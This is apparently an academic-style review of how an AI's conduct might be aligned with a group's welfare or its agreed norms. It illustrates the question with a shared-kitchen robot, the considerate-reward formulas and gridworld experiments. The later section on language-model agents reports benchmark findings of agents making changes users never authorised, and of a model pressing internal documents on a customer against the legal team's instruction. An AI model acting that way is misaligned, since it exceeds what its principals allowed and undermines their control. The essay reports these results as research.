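Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call their approach contractualist, after the tradition in moral philosophy that bases rules on agreement. Its main attraction is that people who disagree about welfare can still agree on a rule. The robot's decision to wash the boards and delay dinner depended on whether cooking with friends again was worth 15 to one student, a number the other nine could dispute indefinitely. But all ten might accept a rule to wash any board that has touched nuts, some because they worry about her health and others because they would want the same protection themselves.

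A rule is also easier to check. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, point out that when a directive concerns conduct itself, an observer can assess that conduct as it happens. Consequences come later, are uncertain, and may be hard to trace to whoever caused them. The student can see a dirty board tonight, but it might take her a term to discover that the robot had been undervaluing her company.

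Social norms also have practical advantages. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, an agent that follows norms has to learn a limited set of constraints, while one that serves everybody's preferences has to infer a great many preferences. The approach also doesn't require unusually benevolent developers, because companies and users who mostly look after themselves could still accept terms that leave each of them better off.

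Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't settle exactly what makes an agreement fair. It may be enough that everyone gains relative to a fair starting position, but they lean towards a stricter test, that the standard must be justifiable to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. If the parties can't agree, designers could use the rules the parties would have agreed on, or each party could run its own system. Separate systems work when each has little effect on outsiders, but they don't help when, for example, ten students share one stove. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that disagreement is most dangerous when a system imposes serious burdens on others. In those cases, they hope the parties can at least negotiate minimum standards.

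Leibo and colleagues object to the idea of finding a common goal for an AI system to serve. In their view, societies hold together because courts, legislatures and manners allow people with lasting disagreements to settle their conflicts, not because their members want the same things underneath. They therefore think an AI system should behave appropriately, which means acting in ways that people in a particular setting approve of. Swearing is appropriate for an assistant that helps write comedy, for example, but not for one that helps a kindergarten teacher.

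Leibo and colleagues would rather have many systems and many sources of authority, whereas most work on pluralistic alignment tries to make a single system represent diverse views better. One company might supply a base model with basic safety and legal safeguards, and communities and app developers would adapt copies to their own standards. Every decision about a shared system has winners and losers, and Leibo and colleagues think a society has to keep the losers engaged as well as pick a large enough group of winners. Ratto and colleagues, who have a related concern, present their scheme of roles and deliberation as an account of what makes it legitimate to combine people's views at all, rather than as another rule for combining them.

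In a university, this could mean that the manufacturer handles fire safety, the university sets a few general rules and the residents of each kitchen decide the rest. Nobody would have to calculate the collective's welfare. The arrangement is appealing between kitchens but helps much less within one, because ten students who share a robot can't each have a copy with different rules about the milk, so they still have to negotiate. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to personalisation, since the group's norms take over as soon as one person's assistant deals with somebody else.

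The theory of appropriateness also challenges the reason for building considerate agents. Early work on AI safety used the example of a cleaning robot whose designers would struggle to specify that it should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside a lost phone. Leibo and colleagues reply that systems built on language models already contain this knowledge and can simply be told to behave as a human janitor would. They expect such systems to fail by losing track of their role, not through indifference to side effects. They are right that the systems have the knowledge, but the systems may not act on it reliably. Libert and colleagues produced large swings by rewording dilemmas, which suggests that an agent may follow a norm on one occasion and ignore it on another.

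Someone who accepts the welfare definition can agree with much of this case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish a decision procedure, the method someone uses to choose, from a standard of rightness, which is what makes the choice right. A robot could follow negotiated rules as its procedure because doing so serves the students' welfare best in the long run. The rules would then matter a great deal, but only as a means to welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that one might justify contractualist principles by their consequences, but for them the point of the approach is to avoid ranking consequences on a single scale.

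The remaining disagreement is about what the robot should do when it is confident that breaking an agreed rule would help. It has a reason to break the rule if the rule is a tool, but should take the matter back to the students if the rule is the target. I think the contractualists have the stronger case when the robot's estimates are private, because students can't rely on a rule when they plan if they know the robot will drop it whenever its own estimates favour doing so.

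### Unjust, outdated, conflicting and silent norms

The most serious objection to conformity is that some norms are bad. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that people once considered the practices of slavery appropriate. They also cite research which found that people ask women more often than men to do necessary but unrewarding tasks, and that women more often volunteer and agree to do them. If all the residents expect the women to clean the kitchen, a robot that learned how to behave from the residents' approval would send its reminders to the women.

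A contractualist can answer that the target was always a standard that one could justify to each resident, not the existing custom, and that the women could reasonably reject this custom. That is a good answer, but it depends heavily on what "reasonably" means. Somebody has to judge what counts as a fair burden, much as they would have to judge what counts as welfare under the rival definition. Real negotiations also tend to favour whoever would lose least by walking away.

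Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues answer the related charge of relativism in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*. They say that the content of norms varies but that researchers can still rigorously study how communities learn, adapt and resolve conflicts. Such a study could show whether an arrangement is likely to last, but an unfair arrangement, such as an unfair division of the cleaning, might also last for years.

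Norms also go out of date. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) describe a group of people and their artificial agents as in equilibrium when the members' values fit the norms that govern them. That fit is lost when a vaccination requirement remains after the pandemic, or when most passengers ignore a strict mask rule. The organisation can then revise the norm, or the members can reflect on their values and perhaps change them. Ajmeri and colleagues also suggest that members could test a norm through low-risk deviations and explain their reasons, so that the violations provide feedback on the norm.

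This would suit the kitchen, where the robot could leave the pan in the drawer for one announced day and ask whether anyone minded. Changing values to fit the norms is more worrying, because the student who gave up on the kitchen and ate cereal in her room had also changed her wishes to fit her surroundings. Ajmeri and colleagues want reflection to preserve autonomy, but their paper is a research agenda and reports no results showing how it would.

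Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what can happen when AI systems hold on to the past. Each simulated user has values, and her circumstances favour certain values over others. As circumstances change, she learns at a rate $w$. Her assistant keeps a running average of her past values, which it updates at a rate $\lambda$, and it pulls her back towards that average with a strength $\alpha$. For a single user in steadily changing circumstances, the model gives

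$$\text{lag} = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w},$$

where the lag is the number of time steps by which her values trail behind. With their default settings of $w = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a user whose assistant exerts no pull is 20 steps behind. A pull of 0.1 makes it 40 steps, and a pull of 0.5 makes it 120.

After a simulated sudden change, users whose assistants influenced them weakly recovered quickly. Users whose assistants influenced them strongly stayed badly adapted and kept relying on their assistants because user and assistant still agreed with each other. If institutions in turn follow what people value, the whole society changes more slowly.

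The assistants in this model hold users to their own past values, which is different from obeying a norm. But conventions survive through precedent, and a robot adds a precedent each night it hangs up the pan. If robots did most of the tidying in a building, a custom could outlast everyone who wanted it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that when a user's values no longer suit her circumstances, an assistant should influence her less and update its model of her faster. This freed the simulated users. But a real assistant would have to know which values suit her circumstances, which is close to knowing what is good for her. Leibo and colleagues propose that systems learn continuously from people's approval and disapproval. This avoids that problem but again raises the problem of unjust customs.

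Even fair and current norms can conflict or run out. Sileno and Zurek treat norms as constraints, which an action either satisfies or violates, and values as objectives, which an action can serve to a greater or lesser degree. In a state $s$, the agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest value $v$ among those in the acceptable region $AR$:

$$a^{*}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\; v(s,a) \quad \text{subject to } (s,a) \in AR$$

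Suppose the house rules are to clean up right after cooking and not to run the tap after ten at night. The robot finishes cooking at five past ten. Washing the pan would be worth 6 to the students, wiping it with a paper towel 4, and leaving it until morning 2. If wiping counts as cleaning, it is the only action that satisfies both rules, so the robot wipes the pan even though washing it would be worth more. If wiping doesn't count, the acceptable region is empty, and the robot has to break a rule because even doing nothing breaks one. Sileno and Zurek have the agent choose which norm to break based on the values at stake, so in this case it would wash the pan.

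When no norm covers an action, a default determines whether it is acceptable. Suppose no rule mentions unlabelled leftovers. Under a permissive default, anything the rules don't forbid is acceptable, so the robot may throw the leftovers out. Under a restrictive default, the robot may do only what the rules expressly permit or require, so it has to leave them, even if they are mouldy.

The students could agree in advance that quiet hours take priority, or that the robot should ask when in doubt. That would cover the cases they foresee, but in other cases the robot needs some idea of what the rules are meant to achieve, and welfare is an obvious candidate. Sileno and Zurek's paper is a conceptual sketch without experiments, but it shows that an agent can treat norms as binding and still need values to decide cases the norms don't cover.

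### Evidence for one role over another

To test how far conformity is a by-product, researchers could give a robot good estimates of the students' value functions but not the house rules, then count how many rules it followed. It would probably wipe the counter, but it probably wouldn't keep the vegetarian's pan separate unless her value function already included her reason for wanting this. Each broken rule that left someone worse off would be evidence that the robot needed norms as a tool.

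Deciding whether to treat an agreed rule as a tool or a target requires cases in which the robot estimates that breaking the rule would be better. The robot could record these cases without acting on them, and the students could judge them later, once they knew how things had turned out. If a justified exception gains 2 and a mistaken one loses 10, the robot has to be right more than five times in six for exceptions to be worthwhile. The threshold should be higher still, because each exception makes the robot harder to predict. The robot might meet that threshold for the frying pan and fall well short for the nut allergy, where one mistake could put someone in hospital. That would favour treating the pan rule as a tool and the allergy rule as a target.

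Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms far more easily than on a way of ranking all consequences. They argue for this but don't measure it. Researchers could test it by asking the residents of some shared kitchens to negotiate rules for their robot, and the residents of others to negotiate how much weight to give each resident's welfare. They could then compare how many groups reached agreement and how often the losers reopened it.

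A high rate of compliance would not by itself show that the rules were good. Ajmeri and colleagues note that existing measures don't distinguish people who have internalized a norm from people who fear the sanctions. A better test is whether the students notice and repair a bad rule sooner than they would a bad welfare estimate. If they do, that is a strong reason to make agreed rules the target. If a bad rule stays in place because the one student it harms keeps losing the vote, the case for judging the robot by her welfare becomes much stronger.

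## Turning the definition into a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a student's welfare can influence what a robot learns only if it affects the robot's reward. A designer could deduct points for specific harms, such as an empty milk carton, an open fridge or an unwashed board, but a hand-written list would always leave something out. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari and colleagues instead give the acting agent a bonus when it finishes its task, based on how well other people can expect to do in the environment it leaves behind. They reuse this formula as the "aligned" reward in their 2024 paper defining pluralistic alignment, which reports no new experiments.

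### A bonus for the state the robot leaves

The acting agent's new reward is

$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal} \\[4pt] \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \displaystyle\sum_{V \in \mathcal{V}} P(V)\, V(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal} \end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $r_1$ is the robot's own reward, such as the 10 points for serving pancakes. The second line applies once the robot's task is over. $\mathcal{V}$ is a finite set of value functions that other people might have, and $P(V)$ is the probability that $V$ is the right one. $V(s')$ is how much the kitchen, as the robot left it, is worth to someone with that value function. The sum averages these values, weighted by their probabilities. The discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies the average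 because other people's turn comes one step later.

The caring coefficients, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, set how much weight the robot gives to its own reward and to other people's. If $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, the robot uses its original reward and ignores everyone else's. If $\alpha_1 = 0$, it gives no weight to its own reward for the pancakes.

In the earlier pancake example, finishing the milk let the robot serve on the second step and left the tea drinker with a value of 2.15. Saving half of it meant serving on the third step and left her with 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha_1 = 1$, finishing the milk and saving it are now worth, respectively,

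$$0.9\,(10 + 0.9\,\alpha_2 \times 2.15) \approx 9 + 1.74\,\alpha_2$$

$$0.81\,(10 + 0.9\,\alpha_2 \times 5) \approx 8.1 + 3.65\,\alpha_2$$

The robot saves the milk if $\alpha_2$ is above about 0.47. If there is only an even chance that she will come in, and nobody will use the kitchen otherwise, the average halves and $\alpha_2$ has to be above about 0.95.

The designer doesn't have to specify how many people there are or what actions they can take. Each value function in the set may belong to a different person, or they may all be guesses about one person. But if ten students share the kitchen and each has one value function with probability 1/10, the bonus is the average of their values, not the total. With both coefficients at 1, the robot gives its own reward ten times the weight of any one student's. To give each student's the same weight as the robot's, the designer has to set $\alpha_2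 = 10$. Alamdari and colleagues also give a version with a separate coefficient for each person, which makes these weights explicit.

The formula assumes that the robot acts first and that the others in the kitchen start only when it has finished. They follow fixed policies, and the designer can neither control them nor offer them incentives. Alamdari and colleagues chose this set-up because they doubt that a robot could get people to cooperate consistently, if at all. The robot must also recognise when its task is over, and somebody has to supply the value functions and their probabilities.

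Because the bonus depends only on the final state, it does not account for harm that has ended by then. A robot could occupy the stove from five until nine, leave the kitchen clean, and lose no reward for delaying other people's dinners.

### Why the robot might never finish

If the bonus at the end of the task is negative, the robot has a reason to delay finishing. Suppose the next student faces a long job and her value is −20 whatever the robot does. With both coefficients at 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, serving the pancakes gives the robot $10 - 0.9 \times 20 = -8$. If it serves on the second step, discounting reduces the loss to 7.2. If it waits another ten steps, the loss is only about 2.5, and if it never serves, the loss is zero. The best policy is therefore never to serve the pancakes, even though this does nothing for the student.

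Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the robot's own reward is negative at every step until it finishes, and at least one policy is certain to finish eventually, whatever state it starts from. Under these conditions, every policy that is optimal under the new reward finishes with probability 1.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal policy left some chance of never finishing. If the robot never finished, it would receive a penalty at every step forever. Because there are finitely many states and actions, the penalties can't shrink towards zero, so without discounting the total reward would be minus infinity. Even a small chance of this makes the policy's expected value minus infinity. A policy that is certain to finish receives penalties for a finite number of steps on average and then a finite bonus, however low. Its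 expected value is therefore finite, so the first policy was not optimal.

The pancake robot fails two of the conditions because it discounts the future and loses no reward by waiting. A designer could fix both by subtracting one point from its reward at each step and setting $\gamma = 1$, so that waiting would lower its reward and no longer shrink the penalty. The argument also requires $\alpha_1$ to be above zero. A perfectly selfless robot gives no weight to its own reward, so the lost points wouldn't affect its choices and it could still stall.

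### Four scenarios in a simulated kitchen

To test the reward, Alamdari and colleagues built a gridworld, a small simulated map of squares, in which agents collect ingredients and prepare a meal. Each action carries a penalty of 1 point. The acting agent goes first and another cook follows. The acting agent learns by Q-learning, which estimates from trial and error how much total reward each action leads to. Both caring coefficients are 1.

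They compared this agent with one that had no bonus and with one based on an earlier method. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) rewards an agent for remaining able to carry out other tasks after the current one. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it, so it loses part of the bonus. This method always uses the agent's own value functions. Without discounting, the basic version of its reward is a special case of the considerate reward in which every $V$ belongs to the acting agent. In the kitchen, the agent based on this method considered the next cook's task, but evaluated it as if it would do the task itself, with its own body and abilities.

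For each method, the table shows how many extra steps the acting agent needed, followed by how many extra steps the next cook needed. Both numbers are relative to the steps that agent or cook would have needed from the original state without considering anyone else. A minus sign means steps saved, and ∞ means the next cook could not complete the task.

| Scenario | No bonus | Agent imagines its own future tasks | Agent considers the next cook |
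|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, ∞ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, ∞ | 1, ∞ | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the agent takes ingredients from the fridge. Without a bonus, it leaves the door open, which ruins the rest of the food. With either bonus, it spends one step closing the door. The two cooks have the same abilities here, so it makes no difference whose future the agent imagines.

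In Peanut, cooking contaminates the kitchen. One step of cleaning is enough for most people, but the next cook has an allergy and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps. The baseline agent cleans for only one step because it has no allergy and would need no more than that itself. Only the considerate agent disinfects. This case matters most for pluralism because the baseline agent fails by assuming that everyone else is like it.

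The same assumption has a milder effect in Salt. The next cook can't finish unless the salt shaker goes back on the shelves. The acting agent is tall, and if it expects to cook next itself, it may put the salt on the top shelf, where the next cook, who is shorter, needs an extra step to reach it. The considerate agent puts the salt within her reach with no extra effort.

Cookies is the only scenario in which nothing goes wrong without a bonus. The next cook wants to bake, and preheating the oven takes two steps. The acting agent doesn't need the oven, but it spends one step turning it on, which saves her both steps. The baseline agent does the same because it plans as if it will bake the cookies itself.

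Most of these choices are easy. In Salad and Peanut, the agent can save the next cook from complete failure by taking one or two steps, so even a small caring coefficient would be enough if the value function gave failure a large penalty. The agent loses nothing by choosing the right shelf. The exact weight makes much difference only in Cookies, where the agent gives up 1 to save someone else 2 and does so only if $\alpha_2$ is above 1/2.

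The agent also knew the next cook's value function with certainty, so Peanut shows that the agent acts correctly on information about an allergy, not that it can discover one. Suppose instead that the cook loses 100 points if she fails, and the agent thinks she has an allergy with probability $p$. With both coefficients at 1, disinfecting is worth the extra step if $100p$ is more than 1. If the agent puts the chance at half a percent, it only cleans, and a cook who does have the allergy is still shut out.

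The comparison with Krakovna and colleagues also has limits. In their experiments, the agent considered future tasks with every possible goal state, without knowing what anyone wanted. The kitchen baseline had better information about the tasks, but it lacked an important safeguard against interfering with people. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent with the basic future-task bonus in every episode took a dish off the conveyor belt before a person could eat it, because losing the dish would have ruled out some of its own future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues stopped this by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so the agent gained no bonus for saving a dish that someone would have eaten anyway.

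A considerate robot could interfere in a similar way if its value functions cover only tomorrow's students, because it is then rewarded for hiding the milk from someone who wants it tonight. Alamdari and colleagues include a variant that compares the final state with the initial one, but they leave the more refined comparison to future work.

### The cost of caring too much

The kitchen experiment fixed the caring coefficients at 1. To see what happens when $\alpha_2$ changes, Alamdari and colleagues used Craft-World, a gridworld inspired by Minecraft. Two agents enter one after the other, and each has to make a box. An agent collects wood and a hammer, picks up a key, goes to the factory and then leaves. There is only one key, which agents can store in either of two places. If the first agent leaves with the key, the second can't make a box.

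In the 2021 preprint, Alamdari and colleagues trained the first agent 700 times, raising $\alpha_2$ from 0 to 7 in increments of 0.01. The agent lost 1 point for each step it took and another 12 for leaving extra wood at the factory. At $\alpha_2 = 0$, it left with the key. Once $\alpha_2$ was above zero, it returned the key on its way out, which reduced its own reward little or not at all and helped the second agent greatly. As $\alpha_2$ rose further, it left the key near the door where the second agent would enter and carried extra materials to the factory for it. By then the first agent was losing more than the second gained, and the average reward of the two fell.

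This result follows from the arithmetic. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, the agent accepts any loss smaller than $\alpha_2$ times the other agent's gain. Suppose carrying wood lowers its own reward by 12 points and raises the next agent's by 4. At $\alpha_2 = 1$ it leaves the wood alone. Once $\alpha_2$ is above 3, it carries the wood, and their combined reward falls by 8 points. Without discounting, and with accurate value functions, an agent with equal coefficients maximises the sum of the two rewards, so no other setting can produce a higher total. The experiment confirms that the agents learned to act as the formula implies. The group does worse if an agent gives its own task too little weight, which fits the clause in the definition that lets an aligned agent pursue its own goals.

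Equal coefficients give the best total only if everyone's rewards use the same scale. In Craft-World each agent loses a point per step, so the scales match. If a designer recorded a student's evening in minutes and the robot's work in seconds, a robot with $\alpha_2 = 1$ would value a minute of her time as much as a second of its own. Alamdari and colleagues suggest adjusting the coefficients to correct for such differences, though they admit that the right values may be hard to determine.

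The formula also allows a designer to make $\alpha_2$ negative. Alamdari and colleagues warn that the agent would then earn reward by making other people worse off.

### Two agents and one key

A robot that shares a kitchen with people at dinnertime can't wait until it has finished to consider them. For this case, the preprint gives a different formula:

$$r_{\text{sim}}(s,a,s') = \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(r_{ij})\, r^{(i)}_j(s,a,s')$$

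The first sum is over the other people, each with a caring coefficient $\alpha_i$. The second is over the designer's guesses about what person $i$ finds rewarding, and $P(r_{ij})$ is the probability that guess $j$ is right. At every step, the acting agent receives a share of the reward it estimates the others have just received. The designer supplies reward functions instead of value functions because the agent no longer needs to forecast the others' rewards after its own task ends.

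Alamdari and colleagues tested this in Craft-World with both agents present from the start. They removed the option of carrying extra wood or an extra hammer because the number of possible states grows quickly with a second moving agent. The second agent followed fixed priorities, taking the key if it could, then the hammer, then the wood. If another agent had the key, it collected everything else and waited by the storage place at the bottom right until the key was returned.

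The results fell into three ranges, with $\alpha_1 = 1$ throughout:

| Weight on the second agent, $\alpha_2$ | Acting agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

In the first range, the acting agent makes its box and leaves with the key. In the second, it spends one more step putting the key back, which lowers its own result by 1 point and raises the second agent's from −123 to −33, a gain of 90. Returning the key is worthwhile when $90\alpha_2$ is more than 1, so the first switch comes at $\alpha_2 = 1/90$.

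Above $\alpha_2 = 1$, the acting agent lets the other take the key first and waits for it to come back. The acting agent loses 8 points and the other gains 8, so the total stays at −58. At exactly 1, the acting agent has no reason to prefer either order. Adding up welfare can't settle who should go first here, but other ways of scoring a group's welfare could treat the two orders differently.

The first switch depends on a number the researchers chose. The second agent's −123 includes a penalty of −100 for failing to complete its task. If the penalty had been −1,000, the benefit would have been 990 and the switch would have come at 1/990. If it had been only −10, the second agent would have scored −33 whether or not the key was returned. Even a very caring agent would then have gained nothing by putting the key back and making the other wait for it. In a real kitchen, someone has to decide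 how bad it is when a student can't cook, and the robot's behaviour may depend entirely on that decision.

The experiment also couldn't show what would happen if both agents learned, because one followed a fixed policy. If both had learned with coefficients above 1, each might have waited for the other to take the key.

### Where the value functions come from

In the experiments that used value functions, Alamdari and colleagues trained the other agents first, which fixed those agents' policies and produced the value functions that were then given to the acting agent. In the first Craft-World experiment, they trained the other agents for 400,000 steps, then the acting agent for 700,000 steps at each setting of $\alpha_2$. Nobody can train a student this way to obtain her value function. The researchers acknowledge in the preprint that they did not try to work out how to obtain a realistic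 distribution.

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes an agent that imagines trading places with another agent and uses its own experience to estimate how good that state would be. A selfishness setting determines how much weight the agent gives this estimate relative to its own prospects. In one test, a robot shared a room with a cat, and each could injure the other in a collision. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often but took longer to learn to stay safe, partly because a selfish robot that injured the cat removed its only source of danger.

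The swap works when both agents want to avoid the same things, such as injury. It would fail in the Peanut scenario, because a robot without an allergy would imagine itself in the student's place, still without the allergy. The method also required the cat's location even when the robot couldn't see the cat.

Later work still depends on the agent sharing the experiences of the person it helps. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, combine imagined perspective-taking with a penalty for damage. Their gridworld is based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, who smashed a water vat to save a child, and their agent earned an explicit reward only for reaching a goal quickly. When the vat was empty of people, the agent went around it without breaking it in about 99% of late training episodes. When someone was trapped away from its shortest path, it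 made a detour to free them nearly every time, while an agent with only the goal reward never did. But the agent could fall into a vat itself, so it could learn the value of being trapped from its own experience. A robot can't learn most of what it needs to know about a student this way, such as how much she misses cooking with friends, because it will never have those experiences.

Language models are trained on text about many things that a robot can't experience. Wang (2024), in *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, builds on the considerate reward by using GPT-3.5 to score each event in a small gridworld from −10 to 10. The agent ran into a vase 215 times in 300 test episodes without these scores, but learned to avoid it completely with them.

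A second test showed a problem with adding up the scores. The agent had to choose between a path that would break ten vases and one that would kill a person. GPT-3.5 gave −3 for each vase and −10 for the death, so breaking the ten vases counted as three times as bad as killing someone. Wang corrected this by also asking the model to compare whole paths, and the agent eventually stopped killing the person. A scale that ends at −10 cannot represent a harm thousands of times worse than a broken vase. The model was also scoring how desirable an event was in general, whereas $V(s')$ describes how a particular person will fare afterwards.

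Even the right value functions are difficult to compute for a large environment. The exact version of Krakovna and colleagues' method ran out of memory on a puzzle with only three boxes. When a neural network estimated the values instead, the agent still caused about one side effect per episode in the same puzzle, compared with three for an agent without any bonus.

People also change what they do in response to a robot, which the fixed policies rule out. The students may stop washing their boards if the robot washes every one, or stop buying milk if it always saves some. A value function estimated in September would assume that people still washed up and shopped, so by December the robot could be planning around habits that people had dropped because of its help. The preprint suggests that a household robot working while the residents are out might come reasonably close to the model, but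 the residents still adjust when they come home.

### Agents built on language models

By 2026, many AI agents run on language models and use tools such as email and calendars. Unlike agents in the gridworlds, they have no short list of states, often have no clear point at which the task is over, and affect people whom nobody has listed. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) attributes some of these agents' failures to the lack of an explicit "stakeholder model", a representation of whom they serve, whom they might affect and what they owe to each. The set of value functions in the considerate reward is a simple version of such a model, because it represents other people's interests separately from the agent's task.

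*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often these agents do more than their users asked. The benchmark has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer about an outage, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket. Across 2,211 runs by eleven models, 15.2% included a change that the user had not authorised. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, and so would pass a test of task completion alone, 12.8% included such a change.

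Ambiguous requests caused much of the unauthorised behaviour. When a request could refer to either of two emails, for instance, the models acted without asking in 38.8% of runs, although they had been instructed to ask. Excluding ambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs still contained an unauthorised change. Overall rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and models that were about equally good at finishing tasks could have very different rates.

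These are side effects in a setting much closer to real use than Craft-World. But whether an action was authorised is a different standard from whether it is good for other people. An agent that turned on the oven for the next cook without being asked would fail the authorisation standard, even though this would save her two steps, while an agent that cancelled a colleague's only meeting with her supervisor at a user's explicit request would pass.

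Libert and colleagues, whose nine models gave such different answers to reworded dilemmas, also tested whether each model's choices were coherent enough for alignment to any target to make sense. They ran every scenario with five wordings, five levels of stakes and three versions of who wanted what, for 10,500 runs per model. A coherent model should make the same choice when only the wording changes. Its choice may change as the stakes rise, but it shouldn't switch back and forth. It should also choose predictably instead of splitting its runs evenly between acting and not acting. When one option is better for everyone involved and the people in charge permit it, the model should choose that option.

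The score combines the four measures and has a maximum of 1. Kimi K2.6 had the highest average across the three jobs, at 0.75, and GPT-5.4 had the lowest, at 0.53. A high score in one job did not guarantee a high score in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak but 0.21 when it worked for a financial service and a customer asked about its data policy. In that job, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes insisted on giving the customer details from internal documents after the legal team had said the documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

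The results were not all bad. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and job wavered much as the stakes changed. In a third job, the agent could recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who had already refused one because of her budget. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 96% of runs when the extra cost was trivial and in 2% when it was half her monthly pension. Its recommendations appear sensitive to her welfare, at least in this case.

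The score doesn't measure such sensitivity. A model that reliably ignored every chemical leak, however large, would do well on the first three measures. The fourth comes closest to the considerate reward, since a robot that gives everyone's interests positive weight will choose an option that is better for all of them. Agents in a gridworld automatically do well on the first measure, because their state is a list of positions, with no wording to change. If a language model agent had to judge a kitchen's value to a student from a written description, its estimate might change with the wording. The scripted scenarios each involve a single choice, so they don't show how often this would matter over a long task. The models in the study are also no longer the newest.

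In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) found that the moral features models identify were more stable. They gave eight models 1,000 short moral cases, with and without distractions such as irrelevant details or an unrelated chat, and asked them to list the morally relevant features. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed much the same. Average similarity scores were between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for answers to unrelated cases.

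Both findings can be true, since a model may identify a leak as a threat to a school and still give a different decision when someone rewords its instructions. Kilov and colleagues caution that performance on written cases doesn't establish moral competence in practice. They also note that a model that gave the same generic list every time would look perfectly stable.

None of these studies trained a language model agent on the considerate reward or measured how other people fared after the agent had finished. To test this more directly, researchers could keep the office tasks and add a second simulated worker who uses the same calendar and inbox afterwards. They could then count how many more or fewer steps the second worker needs because of what the first agent did, as Alamdari and colleagues did in the kitchen. They could also give the second worker a need that the first agent doesn't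 share, such as relying on a screen reader that can't handle images of text, and see whether the first agent takes it into account.

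## Specifying the welfare of a group

A tester can record that an agent saved the next worker two steps, but if the agent saves one worker four steps and adds three for another, the tester has to decide whether that is an improvement. "Maximizing the social welfare of the collective" has no definite meaning until a designer decides who belongs to the collective, what counts as each member's welfare, how to compare and combine it across members, and over what period to measure it.

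### Who counts and what counts

The considerate reward gives the robot a bonus based on other people's value functions, so the list of value functions determines who belongs to the collective. If the night cleaner's value function is missing, the robot loses no reward by harming her. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar set-up with one objective for each stakeholder, which requires the designer to identify every stakeholder first. Designers also have a practical reason to keep the list short, because most existing algorithms of this kind are efficient only for a few objectives, and most work considers two to four, far fewer than a kitchen with ten students would need.

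Membership can also depend on what the robot does. Suppose nine students each have a welfare of 6 and the student with the nut allergy has 2, for an average of 5.6. If the robot makes the kitchen so unpleasant that she stops coming, and the designer drops her from the list, the average rises to 6 even though the total falls from 56 to 54. A robot that maximises the average welfare of those who remain can raise that average by driving away the person who fares worst. The designer can prevent this by fixing the list in advance, but the list has to include people who have already stopped using the kitchen.

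Alamdari and colleagues also allow the designer to treat a subgroup as one member, with its own caring coefficient. If the nine punctual students form one subgroup, the student with the allergy forms another, and each subgroup's value is its members' average, then equal coefficients give her as much weight as the other nine together. This might be a good way to protect her, but a designer could also give her that weight by accident when sorting people into categories.

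A welfare measure that applies a value function only to the final state leaves out how the kitchen got there. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* gives the example of one person who wants dessert after the main course and another who wants it first. Once they have eaten both, the final state is the same in either case. To represent such preferences, the designer has to reward whole histories instead of single steps, or record the order in the state.

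### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

In the milk example, the robot saved half the carton if its caring coefficient for the tea drinker was above about 0.47. Her tea was worth 5 and each leg of the walk to the shop was worth −1. If the designer had recorded these rewards as 2 and −0.4 instead, the tea drinker would behave the same way, because multiplying all her rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which of her options is best. But a robot with a caring coefficient of 1 would now finish the milk, because it would count her loss as only 40% as large.

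Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that the scale of a person's reward function $R$ can't be recovered from her behaviour, because her best policy stays the same if $R$ becomes $aR + b$, with $a$ above zero. Someone who watches her for long enough may be able to work out a reward function that explains her choices, but doubling that function would explain them equally well. Yet doubling one person's rewards can change which policy has the highest total reward across the group.

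For this reason, Alamdari and colleagues list differences of scale among the limitations of *Be Considerate*, and call them a classic philosophical problem. Adjusting the caring coefficients could correct for these differences, but designers also use the coefficients to give someone priority, and the two uses are mathematically identical. A coefficient of 10 might correct for a student's rewards being recorded at a tenth of their proper scale, or it might mean that the designer cares about her ten times as much.

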